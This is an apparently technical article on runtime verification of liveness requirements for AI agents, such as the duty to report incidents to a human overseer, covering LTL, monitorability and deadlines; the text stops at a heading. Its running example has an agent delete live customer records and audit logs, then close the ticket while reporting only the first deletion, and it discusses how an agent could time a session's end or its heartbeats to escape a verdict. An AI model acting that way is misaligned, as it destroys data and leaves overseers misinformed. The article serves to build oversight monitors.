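# Runtime verification of liveness requirements for deployed AI systems

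## What a requirement to report eventually says, and what a monitor sees

Runtime verification means checking a computer system against a written requirement while the system runs, or afterwards from its logs. The name dates from a 2001 workshop, and most of the work since then concerns ordinary software. A liveness requirement is a requirement that something happen eventually, with no deadline. Both ideas now apply to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as running a command or sending a message. People who deploy these agents want to hear about incidents, so an obvious liveness requirement is that the agent eventually report every incident to the human who oversees it.

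Suppose a company uses an agent to free disk space on its servers and has told it to report any loss of data. One session runs like this:

| Step | What the agent does or observes | Propositions that hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the ticket: free some disk space | none |
| 2 | Lists the folders by size | none |
| 3 | Deletes a folder that held live customer records | incident |
| 4 | Sees an error from the customer database | none |
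| 5 | Restores the folder from last night's backup | none |
| 6 | Messages the overseer about the deletion | report |
| 7 | Deletes a second folder, which held audit logs | incident |
| 8 | Closes the ticket, which ends the session | end |

This ordered record, with one entry per step, is a trace. Requirements refer to propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a single step, rather than to details such as folders or tickets. The right-hand column lists the propositions that hold at each step. A labeller, which may be a short program or another language model, fills in that column. "End" is easy to label, but "report" is hard, because the labeller must decide, for example, whether a message that reads "cleanup finished, one folder restored" tells the overseer that customer records vanished for a while. Labellers get such cases wrong, and their errors carry over to whatever uses the labels.

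A monitor reads the labelled trace step by step and gives a verdict on the requirement after each step. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) calls this online monitoring when it happens alongside the running system, and offline monitoring when the monitor works through a recording. Many monitors are deterministic finite automata (DFAs), finite-state machines in which the current state and input determine the next state. For reports after incidents, two states are enough: "nothing owed" and "report owed". A step with a report leads to "nothing owed", a step with an incident and no report leads to "report owed", and any other step leaves the state unchanged. On the trace above, the DFA stays in "nothing owed" for two steps, moves to "report owed" at step 3, returns to "nothing owed" at step 6, and moves to "report owed" again at step 7, where it remains.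 An incident still without a report is an open obligation, and the DFA's state records only whether one exists. It is harder to decide which verdict a monitor should give mid-session, when an obligation is open and the agent is still working.

### Checking the behaviour instead of the model

The older alternative is model checking, which examines every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the system. It is a much stronger method for liveness. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) gave a procedure for any system with finitely many states. The procedure builds a graph of all the states and the moves between them, deletes the states in which a report occurs, and looks for an infinite path that starts at an incident and stays within what remains. Only paths on which no process waits forever for its turn count. If such a path exists, the system can stay silent forever after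 an incident; otherwise, a report eventually follows every incident. An infinite path in a finite graph must revisit a state, so in practice the model checker searches for a loop that contains no report.

A monitor cannot use this method. Leucker and Schallhart point out that the entries of an observed trace usually show a few variables of interest rather than the system's full state, so two identical entries do not prove that the system can repeat the same loop forever. An agent that has polled a server forty times and received the same answer each time may be stuck, or it may send its report on the forty-first try.

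Testing is closer to runtime verification. A tester picks a finite set of inputs before release and compares the outputs with the expected ones. In runtime verification, the inputs come from actual use, and a tool usually generates the monitor from a formal requirement, whereas a tester would write the check by hand. Leucker and Schallhart describe a monitor left inside the finished product as a kind of "testing forever". Its coverage is limited to the sessions that actually happen.

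Model checking is the stronger method, but it needs a model, and for some systems nobody can write one. Leucker and Schallhart made this argument in 2008 about software assembled from independent services, which they already described as autonomous agents acting under contracts. The overall behaviour of such software depends so heavily on the parties involved that analysing it before execution becomes, in their words, "next to impossible". Runtime verification still works on these systems because it needs only the observed behaviour of a black box.

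A language-model agent looks like an extreme case of the same problem. Its developers have every weight of the network, but the weights don't describe when the agent will report, and its surroundings include users and web pages that no one can list in advance. Proving liveness by hand is no easier. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) notes that such a proof rests on a well-foundedness argument, which identifies a quantity that decreases as the system works and cannot decrease forever, so the system must eventually reach its goal. A language model has no obvious quantity of this kind. All this is an inference from ordinary software to language models, though it is hard to see where it would fail.

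### Writing the requirement down

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for such requirements. Pnueli adapted its two basic operators, F and G, from a tense logic that philosophers had studied, and X and U were added later to form the standard version. Each formula is true or false at a given step of an infinite trace.

- F p ("eventually p") holds at a step if p holds there or at some later step. F report is true at steps 1 to 6 of the example.
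- G p ("always p") holds if p holds there and at every later step. G ¬incident, where ¬ means "not", is false at steps 1 to 7, because of the second deletion.
- X p ("next p") holds if p holds one step later. X report is true at step 5 and at no other step up to 7.
- p U q ("p until q") holds if q holds now or later and p holds at every step before that. The formula ¬end U report is true at steps 1 to 6. At step 7 it is false, since the session ends before any further report.

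F report is hard to evaluate at step 7 because LTL describes infinite traces and this one ends. Alpern and Schneider treat a terminating program as repeating its final state forever, which makes F report false at steps 7 and 8. Anyone applying this convention has to know that the session is really over.

The most important combination for reporting is G(incident → F report), where the arrow means "if ... then". Pnueli read formulas of this form as "whenever the first thing is true, the second will eventually follow", and his main example was an operating system that answers every request. He treated the present as part of the future, so a report in the same step as the incident counts.

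The formula does not match reports with incidents. If the agent had deleted both folders before step 6 and mentioned only one of them, that report would still have satisfied both obligations. Requiring one report per incident takes a separate proposition for each incident.

### Safety, liveness and the four forms of the example

The distinction between safety and liveness comes from work on programs in which several processes run at once. In 1967, Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that a program gives no wrong answer when it stops, and that it does stop. Lamport later recalled that few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to stop, so he generalised both ideas. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) wrote that a safety property "states that something will not happen", and a liveness property states that something must happen.

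"Safety" is a technical term here and has little to do with harm. For example, "never use an exclamation mark" is a safety requirement, whereas an agent that leaks medical records and never reports the leak breaks a liveness requirement.

Lamport's wording is informal, and Alpern and Schneider gave an exact version eight years later. They treat a property P as the set of infinite traces that satisfy the requirement. Here σ is an infinite trace, σᵢ is its first i steps, α is any finite trace and β is any infinite continuation.

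- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ lies in P.

When a system violates a safety requirement, the violation becomes certain at some step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. No finite number of steps can make a violation of a liveness requirement certain, because every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the requirement.

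Alpern and Schneider concede that nobody can prove such a definition correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are not precise notions. But they argue that no looser definition of liveness would work. If some finite trace had no continuation that satisfied the requirement, that trace would itself be a bad thing that the requirement forbids, so the requirement would be partly a safety requirement.

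The reporting duty can take four forms, which do not all fall into the same class. Xᵏ means k copies of X in a row, and ∨ means "or".

| Form | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One-off report | F report | liveness |
| Report after every incident | G(incident → F report) | liveness |
| Deadline version | G(incident → (report ∨ X report ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ report)) | safety |
| Report before the session ends | G(incident → (¬end U report)) | neither |

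The requirement to report once is a liveness property because an agent that has not yet reported can always still do so. It is a poor requirement, though, because the message at step 6 permanently satisfies it, and the agent may then delete anything without reporting it.

The requirement to report after every incident is also a liveness property, because any finite trace can be made to satisfy it by adding a report and then no further incidents forever. Alpern and Schneider call this form "leads-to" and use it to reject a narrower definition, absolute liveness, under which a satisfying trace must still satisfy the property after arbitrary steps are added to the front. The requirement to report once passes this test, but the requirement to report after every incident fails it, since a trace with no incidents or reports satisfies the formula until an incident is added to the front. The property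 that makes it fail is useful to an overseer, because each new incident creates a new obligation to report, as the one at step 7 does.

Adding a deadline turns the reporting requirement from a liveness property into a safety property. With a deadline of k = 2 steps, the agent may report at step 3, 4 or 5, and a monitor can declare a violation once step 5 passes without a report. The message at step 6 is one step late. With k = 3, that message is on time, and the agent would have until step 10 to report the second incident. Pnueli knew that people would ask whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, but he left such questions outside the scope of his logic. A monitor can check a requirement with a deadline more easily than one without, provided that someone can justify the choice of k.

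The fourth form combines a safety requirement (the session never ends while an obligation is open) with a liveness requirement (every incident eventually leads to a report), and it belongs to neither class. It is not liveness because the session ends at step 8 with an open obligation, and no continuation can repair that. An agent that causes an incident and then keeps its session open forever without reporting it also violates the requirement, but no finite prefix of its trace proves the violation, so the requirement is not safety either. Alpern and Schneider split "until" into a safety part and a liveness part in the same way.

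They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained without it. For any property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P. It excludes exactly the traces that have a finite prefix with no continuation in P. Let L consist of the traces in P and all traces outside S. The traces in both S and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in L. If a finite trace has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

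The theorem lets someone who writes requirements for an agent divide any requirement into a part that can fail at a definite step, where a monitor can catch it, and a part that cannot. The division has to cover the whole list of requirements together, because a finite trace may violate two requirements jointly even when no finite trace can violate either one alone. This follows from Alpern and Schneider's second theorem, which shows that if a system has more than one possible state, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties.

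### Liveness requirements that researchers have proposed for agents

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) contains the most explicit catalogue for agents. It models a "host agent", which takes a user's request, breaks it into sub-tasks and hands these to other agents or tools. It also models a single sub-task from creation to completion or failure. It lists 30 properties across the two models and labels 12 of them liveness. The first two formulas below are among those 12, and the third is labelled "fairness".

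- `AG(Req_U → AF Resp_H)`: every user request eventually receives a response from the host agent.
- `AG(state = CREATED → AF(state ∈ {COMPLETED, ERROR, CANCELED}))`: every sub-task eventually comes to an end.
- `AG(A2A_Call → AF A2A_Response)`: every call to another agent over the Agent-to-Agent protocol eventually receives a response.

The extra letter A means "on every possible future". It comes from branching-time logic, which describes the tree of possible behaviors of a system, whereas a monitor observes only one branch. The difference matters little for these formulas because, as Emerson and Lei observe in *Modalities for Model Checking*, a linear formula used as a program specification already carries an implicit "for all futures". One can therefore drop the A's and check G(request → F response) on each trace as it comes. Other entries in the catalogue cannot be converted this way.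 For example, `EF(Resp_H)` requires only that some possible future contain a reply, so one trace without a reply does not refute it.

All three formulas have the leads-to form, so they are all liveness requirements under Alpern and Schneider's definition, whatever their label. By that definition, 15 of the catalogue's 30 requirements are liveness requirements, including three that Allegrini and colleagues classify under completeness and fairness.

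None of the 30 formulas concerns a report to a human overseer. The first comes closest, but a user's request triggers it rather than an incident, and an agent can satisfy it by answering "done, 40 gigabytes freed" without mentioning that the audit logs are gone. The second doesn't require a report either, since a sub-task that ends in ERROR satisfies it even if nobody is told about the error. Allegrini and colleagues did not test their formulas on a running system. They name deriving formal models from an agent's code and searching those models for violations as the next step.

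## What theory proves about verdicts on an unfinished trace

The formulas in Allegrini and colleagues' catalogue describe infinite traces, but a monitor in a live session has only the steps taken so far. Those steps are enough to settle some requirements, but no finite number of steps can settle others. The reporting duty can be either kind, depending on its wording.

### Good prefixes, bad prefixes and the undecided rest

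A prefix is the part of a trace that a monitor has read so far. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi call a prefix good if every continuation satisfies the requirement and bad if every continuation violates it. In the example session, the first six steps form a good prefix for F report, because the message at step 6 stays in the trace whatever the agent does next. The first three steps form a bad prefix for G ¬incident.

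Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, introduced a three-valued verdict for such partial observations. If u is the trace so far and φ is the requirement, the verdict is:

- satisfied for good, if uw satisfies φ for every infinite continuation w;
- violated for good, if uw violates φ for every infinite continuation w;
- undecided, in all other cases.

A monitor that follows these rules never has to withdraw a final verdict, but its verdict is often "undecided".

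Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, treat "undecided" as the absence of a verdict rather than a third truth value. One reason is that combining two undecided requirements can give either a decided or an undecided one. Before the first step, F report and F ¬report are both undecided, but "F report or F ¬report" is already certain, because the first step will either contain a report or not. "F report or F incident" also has two undecided halves, but is itself undecided. So a monitor cannot work out the verdict on a compound requirement from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad and colleagues instead assign each formula the full sets of its good and bad prefixes. The sets for a compound formula can be worked out from those of its parts, and Amjad and colleagues use them to prove that the three-valued reading carries the same information as ordinary LTL. Their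 proofs fill more than 2,900 lines for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

### Two proofs about reporting

The one-off report, F report, is the easier case. Let u be any finite trace. If u contains a report, so does every continuation of u, so u is a good prefix. If u contains no report, it is neither good nor bad, because the agent may report at the next step or may never report. A monitor can therefore confirm a one-off report at the step where it occurs but can never refute one, so if the agent never reports, the verdict stays "undecided" forever.

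For the report after every incident, G(incident → F report), a monitor can do neither. Let u again be any finite trace, and compare two ways in which it might continue:

- The agent reports at every step from then on. Every incident, old or new, has a report at the same step or later, so the whole trace satisfies the requirement.
- The agent causes one more incident and then does nothing forever. That incident never gets a report, so the whole trace violates the requirement.

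Since u has a continuation of each kind, it is neither good nor bad. The argument holds whatever u contains, so it covers the empty trace, the eight steps of the example and a ten-year log. The three-valued verdict is therefore "undecided" at every step of every session.

Amjad and colleagues give essentially this proof for requests and acknowledgements, and conclude that "no run-time monitor will ever be useful for this property". They are right that a monitor can't reach a final verdict, but it can be useful without one. The proof also assumes that both continuations are possible. Someone who knows that the session has closed, or that the agent has lost the permissions it would need to cause another incident, can rule out some continuations.

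Progression gives the same result. After each step, it rewrites the formula into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. In the example, G(incident → F report) stays unchanged for two steps, becomes "F report and G(incident → F report)" at step 3, returns to its original form at step 6, and gains F report again at step 7. It never becomes "true" or "false". Amjad and colleagues prove that progression produces a formula equivalent to "true" on exactly the good prefixes and to "false" on exactly the bad ones. A tool matches this result only if its simplifier detects every formula that is always true or always false.

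### Which requirements are monitorable

A requirement is monitorable if every finite trace has some finite extension that is good or bad. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if it has no such extension, so a requirement is monitorable exactly when it has no ugly prefixes. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) credits the definition to Pnueli and Zaks (2006) and gives a version for automata, in which every state of the monitor has a path to a final verdict.

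Papers differ on what "monitorable" means. Amjad and colleagues note that other papers credit Pnueli and Zaks with a weaker condition, which requires only that a property have at least one good or bad prefix. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010) proposed another alternative. The choice of definition doesn't affect the two proofs above. F report is monitorable because adding one step with a report turns any trace into a good prefix. G(incident → F report) fails even the weaker condition because it has no good or bad prefixes.

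The two formulas look alike, but they differ because "report after every incident" combines infinitely many smaller requirements, one for each step i: if an incident occurs at step i, a report occurs at step i or later. Each of these is monitorable, and so are the first hundred together, since any report from step 100 onwards fulfils all of them. Amjad and colleagues prove that any finite combination of monitorable requirements is monitorable, and they use a similar list to show that an infinite combination may not be.

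A monitorable requirement may never get a final verdict, because monitorability only requires that one remain possible. For example, F report is monitorable, but it stays undecided forever if the agent never reports. Amjad and colleagues use the term "strong monitorability" for requirements that get a final verdict on every trace. "The agent reports within its first five steps" is one of these, because whether it holds is known by step 5 at the latest.

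A requirement can also be monitorable for reasons unrelated to its main content. Diekert and colleagues show that any requirement becomes monitorable once the alphabet of possible steps gains one extra letter that the requirement forbids, because the monitor can then look for that letter. The same thing could easily happen with an agent if someone joins G(incident → F report) to the rule "never edit the audit log" and tests the pair. The pair is monitorable because any trace can be extended with an edit to the log, which violates the pair. The monitor still gives no final verdict on reports. Anyone checking a list of requirements for monitorability should therefore also check each one separately.

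### What a deadline changes

With a deadline of k steps, the duty to report incidents becomes a safety requirement, so every violation has a bad prefix, meaning a finite start of the trace that no continuation can fix. If an incident occurs at step i and there is no report at any step from i to i + k, the first i + k steps form a bad prefix.

A monitor can detect every violation of the deadline version, but it can never confirm that the requirement will always be met, because an agent that has behaved well so far may still cause an incident at the next step and then stay silent for k more steps.

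The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that all safety requirements are monitorable. If some continuation of a prefix u violates the requirement, the violation shows up in a bad prefix, so u is either already bad or becomes bad after finitely many more steps of that continuation. If no continuation violates the requirement, u is good. The notes also cover co-safety requirements, such as F report, for which every satisfaction becomes certain after finitely many steps. Some LTL formulas outside these two classes are also monitorable, but not all are.

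Overseers are more likely to think of time in minutes than in steps. Bauer and colleagues also treated a timed version of LTL, but the first papers on the theory of which timed requirements are monitorable appeared only in 2025, according to *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026).

### Four verdicts instead of three

The three-valued verdict on "report after every incident" is the same at step 2, when nothing has gone wrong, as at step 7, when the audit logs have just disappeared. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also proposed a four-valued verdict that separates these cases. It keeps the two final verdicts, as "permanently satisfied" and "permanently violated". When the three-valued verdict is undecided, the monitor evaluates the formula as if the trace had just ended and returns "currently satisfied" or "currently violated". LTL read this way, on traces that end, is known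 as LTLf.

The example session gives these verdicts:

| Step | Propositions | One-off report | Report after every incident | Deadline version, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | none | currently violated | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| 3 | incident | currently violated | currently violated | currently violated |
| 4 | none | currently violated | currently violated | currently violated |
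| 5 | none | currently violated | currently violated | permanently violated |
| 6 | report | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | permanently violated |
| 7 | incident | permanently satisfied | currently violated | permanently violated |
| 8 | end | permanently satisfied | currently violated | permanently violated |

The entries for the deadline version at steps 3 and 4 assume a strict X, under which "X report" is false if there is no next step. Under a lenient X, both entries would be "currently satisfied".

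For the requirement "report after every incident", "currently violated" means only that the agent has yet to report an incident. The agent gets this verdict at step 3, when it deletes the folder and could not reasonably have told anyone yet. It gets the same verdict at step 8, when it has closed the ticket without mentioning the second deletion. An alarm that treats "currently violated" as misconduct would go off after every incident, including those the agent reports one step later.

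The two-state DFA for this requirement already computes the verdict. Its "nothing owed" state corresponds to "currently satisfied", and its "report owed" state to "currently violated". *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (2014) describes permanent verdicts in such machines as trap states, which the machine never leaves once it enters them. The DFA for "report after every incident" has no trap state, since a single step can lead from either state to the other.

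People who work with LTLf sometimes say that every LTLf formula is monitorable, but they use the word in a different sense from the proof above. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014), which covers LTLf and the more expressive LDLf, derives the four verdicts from whether a prefix satisfies the formula as it stands, whether some extension does, and whether every extension does. Each finite trace falls under exactly one of the four verdicts, so a monitor can always give one, but it need not be permanent. For example, adding a step with a report to any finite trace satisfies the LTLf reading of "report after every incident", and adding a step with an incident and no report violates it. A monitor for this formula therefore can't give either permanent verdict while the trace may still grow.

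Amjad and colleagues object that the choice between the two "current" verdicts can be arbitrary. Their example is a flashing light that is required to be on infinitely often. The light seems to be working perfectly, yet the verdict depends on whether the observation stops while it is on or off. The verdict changes back and forth in the same way for an agent that has repeated incidents and reports each one promptly. The objection has less force here, though, because an overseer wants to know whether a report is currently outstanding, whereas it rarely matters whether a flashing light is on at a given instant.

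### Which final verdicts can still come

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, propose checking requirements before deploying a monitor. Their four values describe requirements rather than traces, according to which final verdicts a requirement can produce: satisfaction only, violation only, both, or, for a requirement that is not monitorable, no such guarantee. To define these values, they complete the old classification of prefixes as good, bad or ugly, which leaves out prefixes that are still open. They divide the open prefixes by whether a good extension, a bad extension or both remain possible.

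Applied to the forms of the reporting duty, the classification gives:

| Form | Final verdicts that can occur |
|---|---|
| One-off report | satisfaction only |
| Report after every incident | none |
| Deadline version | violation only |
| Report before the session ends | violation only |

Such a table would save work, because runtime verification tools let a developer attach code to each verdict, and an alarm attached to the violation of F report would never run. The classification also reveals mistakes in how a requirement is written. One example in Chen and colleagues' paper has the same shape as "report before the session ends". They point out that if its leading G is left out, the formula can produce both verdicts instead of only violation. Ordinary monitorability cannot reveal this mistake, since both versions are monitorable.

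The same analysis works for individual states of a monitor, so a program can switch a monitor off once it can no longer reach a final verdict. Chen and colleagues tested their tool, Monic, on 97 standard LTL patterns and six formulas of their own, and report correct results. For the requirement "report after every incident", Monic would give an early warning that no final verdict will come.

### Degrees of violation

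Robust LTL grades violations of a requirement G p by using four bits instead of one. The bits record, in order, whether p holds always, from some point on, infinitely often, and at least once, so 1111 is full satisfaction and 0111 means that p failed only finitely often. In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018) built monitors that report each bit as 1, 0 or undecided. They cite a finding by Bauer and colleagues that 44% of the formulas in one set of experiments were not monitorable, and they show that all of these formulas are monitorable in robust LTL.

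These definitions give little information about the requirement to report after every incident. Here p is "no incident at this step, or a report now or later". Step 1 of the example contains no incident, so the fourth bit becomes 1 immediately. The other three bits stay undecided forever, because reports at every later step would make them all 1, while incidents at every later step without any report would make them all 0. The verdict is therefore ???1 at every step, and the 1 shows only that the agent got through one step without an incident.

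Robust LTL is more useful when a duty depends on a condition, as in "if the messaging service is always up, the agent always reports within k steps". In ordinary LTL, a single outage makes the condition false and frees the agent from the duty for the rest of the trace. In robust LTL, if the service fails only finitely often, the condition has the value 0111. The duty must then have at least that value, so the agent may miss the deadline only finitely often.

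### Comparing the present wait with past waits

The counting semantics instead uses the system's own history. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) starts with two seven-step traces and the requirement that every request eventually receive a grant. In the first trace, requests come at steps 1, 4 and 7 and grants at steps 3 and 6, so the last request is unanswered only because the trace stops there. The second trace has requests at steps 1 and 4 and a single grant, at step 3. The three-valued verdict is "undecided" for both traces and the four-valued verdict is "currently violated" for both, although most people would say that only the second looks broken.

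Their method counts how many steps each past request waited for its grant. For an open request, it counts the wait as if the grant came at the next step. If that wait is no longer than the longest past wait, the verdict is "presumably true", and otherwise it is "presumably false". In the first trace, the request at step 7 would wait one step and the longest past wait is two, so the verdict is presumably true. In the second trace, the request at step 4 would wait at least four steps, so the verdict is presumably false.

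The method gives mixed results on the example session. From step 3 to step 5 the verdict is "presumably false", because there are no earlier reports to compare with and the method treats steps without an incident as waits of zero. The report at step 6 sets the longest wait at three steps, so after the second deletion the verdict is "presumably true" at steps 7 and 8 and would change only at step 10. But the agent closes the ticket at step 8, and the formula does not mention the end of the session. The final verdict on the unreported loss of the audit logs is therefore "presumably true", whereas the four-valued verdict correctly shows an open obligation. The method also gives slow reporters more time. An agent that once took 500 steps to report can take 500 steps again before the verdict changes.

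Bartocci and colleagues concede that formulas with the same meaning can receive different verdicts. They give three equivalent formulas and a trace on which two are presumably false and the third presumably true. They also suggest using a database of earlier traces, which would help with the first incident of a session. Their evidence is ten worked evaluations, chosen to show strengths and weaknesses, and they do not measure how often a presumed verdict turns out to be right.

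Watching more sessions does not remove the limit either. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb) shows that several runs can refute some branching-time requirements that no single run can. For example, two runs refute "a system that can receive a query cannot also close the connection" if one begins with a query and the other with a close. But "report after every incident" applies to each session separately, so each unfinished session remains undecided however many others a monitor has read.

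### Whether graded verdicts add anything

A sceptic can object that none of these refinements creates evidence about the future. Two agents could take the same first seven steps as in the example and then differ at step 8, where one messages the overseer about the audit logs and the other closes the ticket. A monitor that reads only the trace must give both agents the same verdict after step 7, however many verdicts it can choose from. If that verdict is a prediction, it is wrong about one of them. The proof for "report after every incident" shows that every finite trace allows such a pair.

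The counting semantics makes predictions by assuming that future waits will resemble past ones. This is reasonable for a circuit that grants each request after two cycles, but much less safe for a language-model agent, which might report a folder it has already restored and not mention one it cannot recover.

The objection is correct, but an overseer can act without a prediction. The verdict "currently violated" identifies the sessions in which a report is outstanding now. The overseer can then send the agent a reminder or read the log. If the agent was about to report anyway, the reminder is just one unnecessary message. In the example, a rule that keeps a ticket open while the verdict is "currently violated" would have blocked step 8, whatever the agent was going to do next.

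## Making "eventually" checkable: session ends, deadlines and assumptions

A monitor cannot settle "report after every incident" while the trace could still continue in ways that satisfy the requirement and in ways that violate it. To get a final verdict, an operator has to declare the session over so that the trace cannot continue, replace the requirement with one that has a deadline, or write down facts about the system that rule out either all the satisfying continuations or all the violating ones.

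### Ending the trace

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines LTLf, which uses the same formulas as LTL but gives every trace a last step. "Eventually" then means "by the last step", both in F report and in G(incident → F report). The example session ends at step 8 with the loss of the audit logs unreported, so it violates the requirement, and the verdict is final because no more steps can follow. If the session had ended after step 6, it would have permanently satisfied the requirement.

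A monitor usually has no information about which step will be the last. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies progression twice after each step, once as if the trace had just ended and once as if it will continue. At step 7 the first result is "false" and the second is a formula that the agent can still satisfy, so the verdict is "currently violated". Once the operator knows that the session closed at step 8, only the first result counts. It is "false" again, and the agent can no longer repair the violation.

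Some LTL formulas change meaning when the trace is finite. An operator who wants an agent to keep sending heartbeats can write G F heartbeat, which requires infinitely many heartbeats on an infinite trace. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it requires only a heartbeat at the last step. An agent could therefore stay silent all week and satisfy the formula by sending one heartbeat as it shut down. It would violate the formula if it sent a heartbeat every minute but missed the last step. G(incident → F report) still makes sense on a finite trace, but anyone who moves a list of LTL requirements to LTLf should check each formula.

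This approach also assumes that the session ends. De Giacomo and Vardi translate LTLf back into ordinary LTL by adding a proposition, Tail, that holds for as long as the trace lasts. The translation includes the condition Tail U G ¬Tail, which requires the trace to end at some point, and no finite number of steps can show that it never will. So the requirement now says the report must come before the session ends, but it still doesn't limit how long the session can run.

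### Who decides that a session is over

This assumption is usually harmless in business software. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a booking, in which a customer who pays must eventually get a ticket. The paper justifies finite traces by noting that a business process is supposed to reach one of its foreseen end states, but agents often have no such natural end.

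In the example, the agent ends the session by closing the ticket, so it controls when the verdict becomes final. If it leaves the ticket open, the verdict stays at "currently violated" indefinitely. A platform can take this control away from the agent by closing every session after an hour, but that amounts to setting a deadline.

Agents that run for weeks raise the same difficulty. If the operator cuts the log at midnight and treats each day as a finished trace, the agent has almost a day to report an incident at 00:05 but only two minutes to report one at 23:58. Carrying open obligations over to the next day is fairer, but an obligation can then roll over forever without a final verdict.

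Restarts can make the monitor lose track of an obligation. If the monitor begins a fresh trace whenever the agent restarts, it begins in the state "nothing owed", so after a crash between steps 3 and 6 of the example, it would not detect the missing report. The operator can prevent this by storing the monitor's state, which is a single bit for the two-state DFA, outside the agent's process.

Handovers between agents can cause both false violations and missed ones. Suppose the cleanup agent deletes the customer folder and passes the ticket to a second agent, which reports the deletion to the overseer. The cleanup agent's own trace ends in a violation even though the overseer got the report. A joint trace of both agents fixes this, but it is too broad if it includes everything they do. The formula does not match reports with incidents, so a message from the second agent about an unrelated job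 would satisfy it even if nobody reported the deletion. It seems best for a trace to follow the ticket, whichever agent is working on it, much as a trace follows one booking in De Giacomo and colleagues' example.

### Deadlines in steps and in minutes

With a deadline, a monitor can give a final verdict on a missed report without anyone deciding when the session ends. The deadline version introduced earlier counts steps rather than time. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) points out that LTL and LTLf can express the order of events but not the time between them. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds explicit time bounds. In MTL, each entry of the trace has a timestamp, and G(incident → F[0,30] report) means that every incident has a report 0 to 30 time units later.

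The table below shows the end of the example session, with invented clock times. The restore at step 5 takes 40 minutes. The last two columns give the status of the most recent incident.

| Step | Minute (invented) | Propositions | Limit of 3 steps | Limit of 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | incident | open | open |
| 4 | 5 | none | open | open |
| 5 | 6 | none | open | open |
| 6 | 46 | report | met | missed |
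| 7 | 48 | incident | open | open |
| 8 | 49 | end | open | open |

A report sent 42 minutes after the incident meets the three-step limit because the long restore counts as one step. An agent that runs fifty quick searches in a minute and then reports would break the same limit. Oversight usually depends more on how long the overseer goes uninformed than on how many steps the agent chose to take before reporting, so a limit in minutes is usually more useful. However, an agent can exceed a time limit just because a backup server is slow.

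A monitor that checks clock limits only when a new event arrives can report a violation late or never. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) counts an obligation as completed at the first event whose timestamp lies beyond the time window. In the table, the first window closes at minute 34, but the next event comes at minute 46. The monitor would therefore declare the violation 12 minutes late, when it reads the message that reports the incident. The second window closes at minute 78 and no event follows minute 49, so the monitor would never give a verdict on the audit logs. An agent that hangs or crashes after an incident leaves this kind of log. A clock that adds an event to the trace every minute solves the problem.

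Once a report misses its deadline, the monitor's verdict stays "permanently violated", so it gives the overseer no information about later incidents. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (Tian, 2022) addresses this by adding a reset, after which the monitor evaluates the requirement from the present step onwards but keeps the information gained from earlier steps.

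De Giacomo and colleagues offer a different remedy, a compensation constraint, which takes effect only once another constraint is permanently violated. For example, if the agent misses its time limit, the platform must alert the overseer. They also define constraints that apply only while another constraint has a given verdict. An operator could forbid all deletions while "report after every incident" is currently violated. That rule needs no time limit, and a monitor can catch a breach at the step where it happens.

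### Choosing the limit

A short time limit raises false alarms about agents that would have reported later. Extending the limit reduces these alarms, but it then takes longer to detect agents that would never have reported. Suppose ten past reports came 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 20 and 45 minutes after their incidents.

| Limit | Reports that come after the limit | Wait before an alarm about a silent agent |
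|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 of 10 | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 2 of 10 | 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 0 of 10 | 60 minutes |

Each late report does violate the deadline version, so its alarm is false only with respect to the original question of whether the agent reports at all. How much these false alarms matter depends on how rarely the agent fails to report. If it fails to report one incident in 100 and its other waits follow the list above, a ten-minute limit produces about 20 alarms for reports that were on their way and one for the incident that was never reported. Someone who has to read all 21 may stop reading them carefully.

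Past waits therefore help predict how many alarms a limit will raise, but they are a poor basis for choosing the limit. Bartocci and colleagues' counting semantics in effect uses the longest wait so far, which would be 45 minutes here, regardless of the harm done in that time. The better starting point is the moment after which a report no longer helps. If a nightly job overwrites the only backup at 02:00, the overseer needs to hear about a deleted folder early enough to stop that job. If there is enough time before that moment, an operator can use two limits, a short one that sends the agent a reminder and a longer one that alerts a person.

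### Watchdog counters

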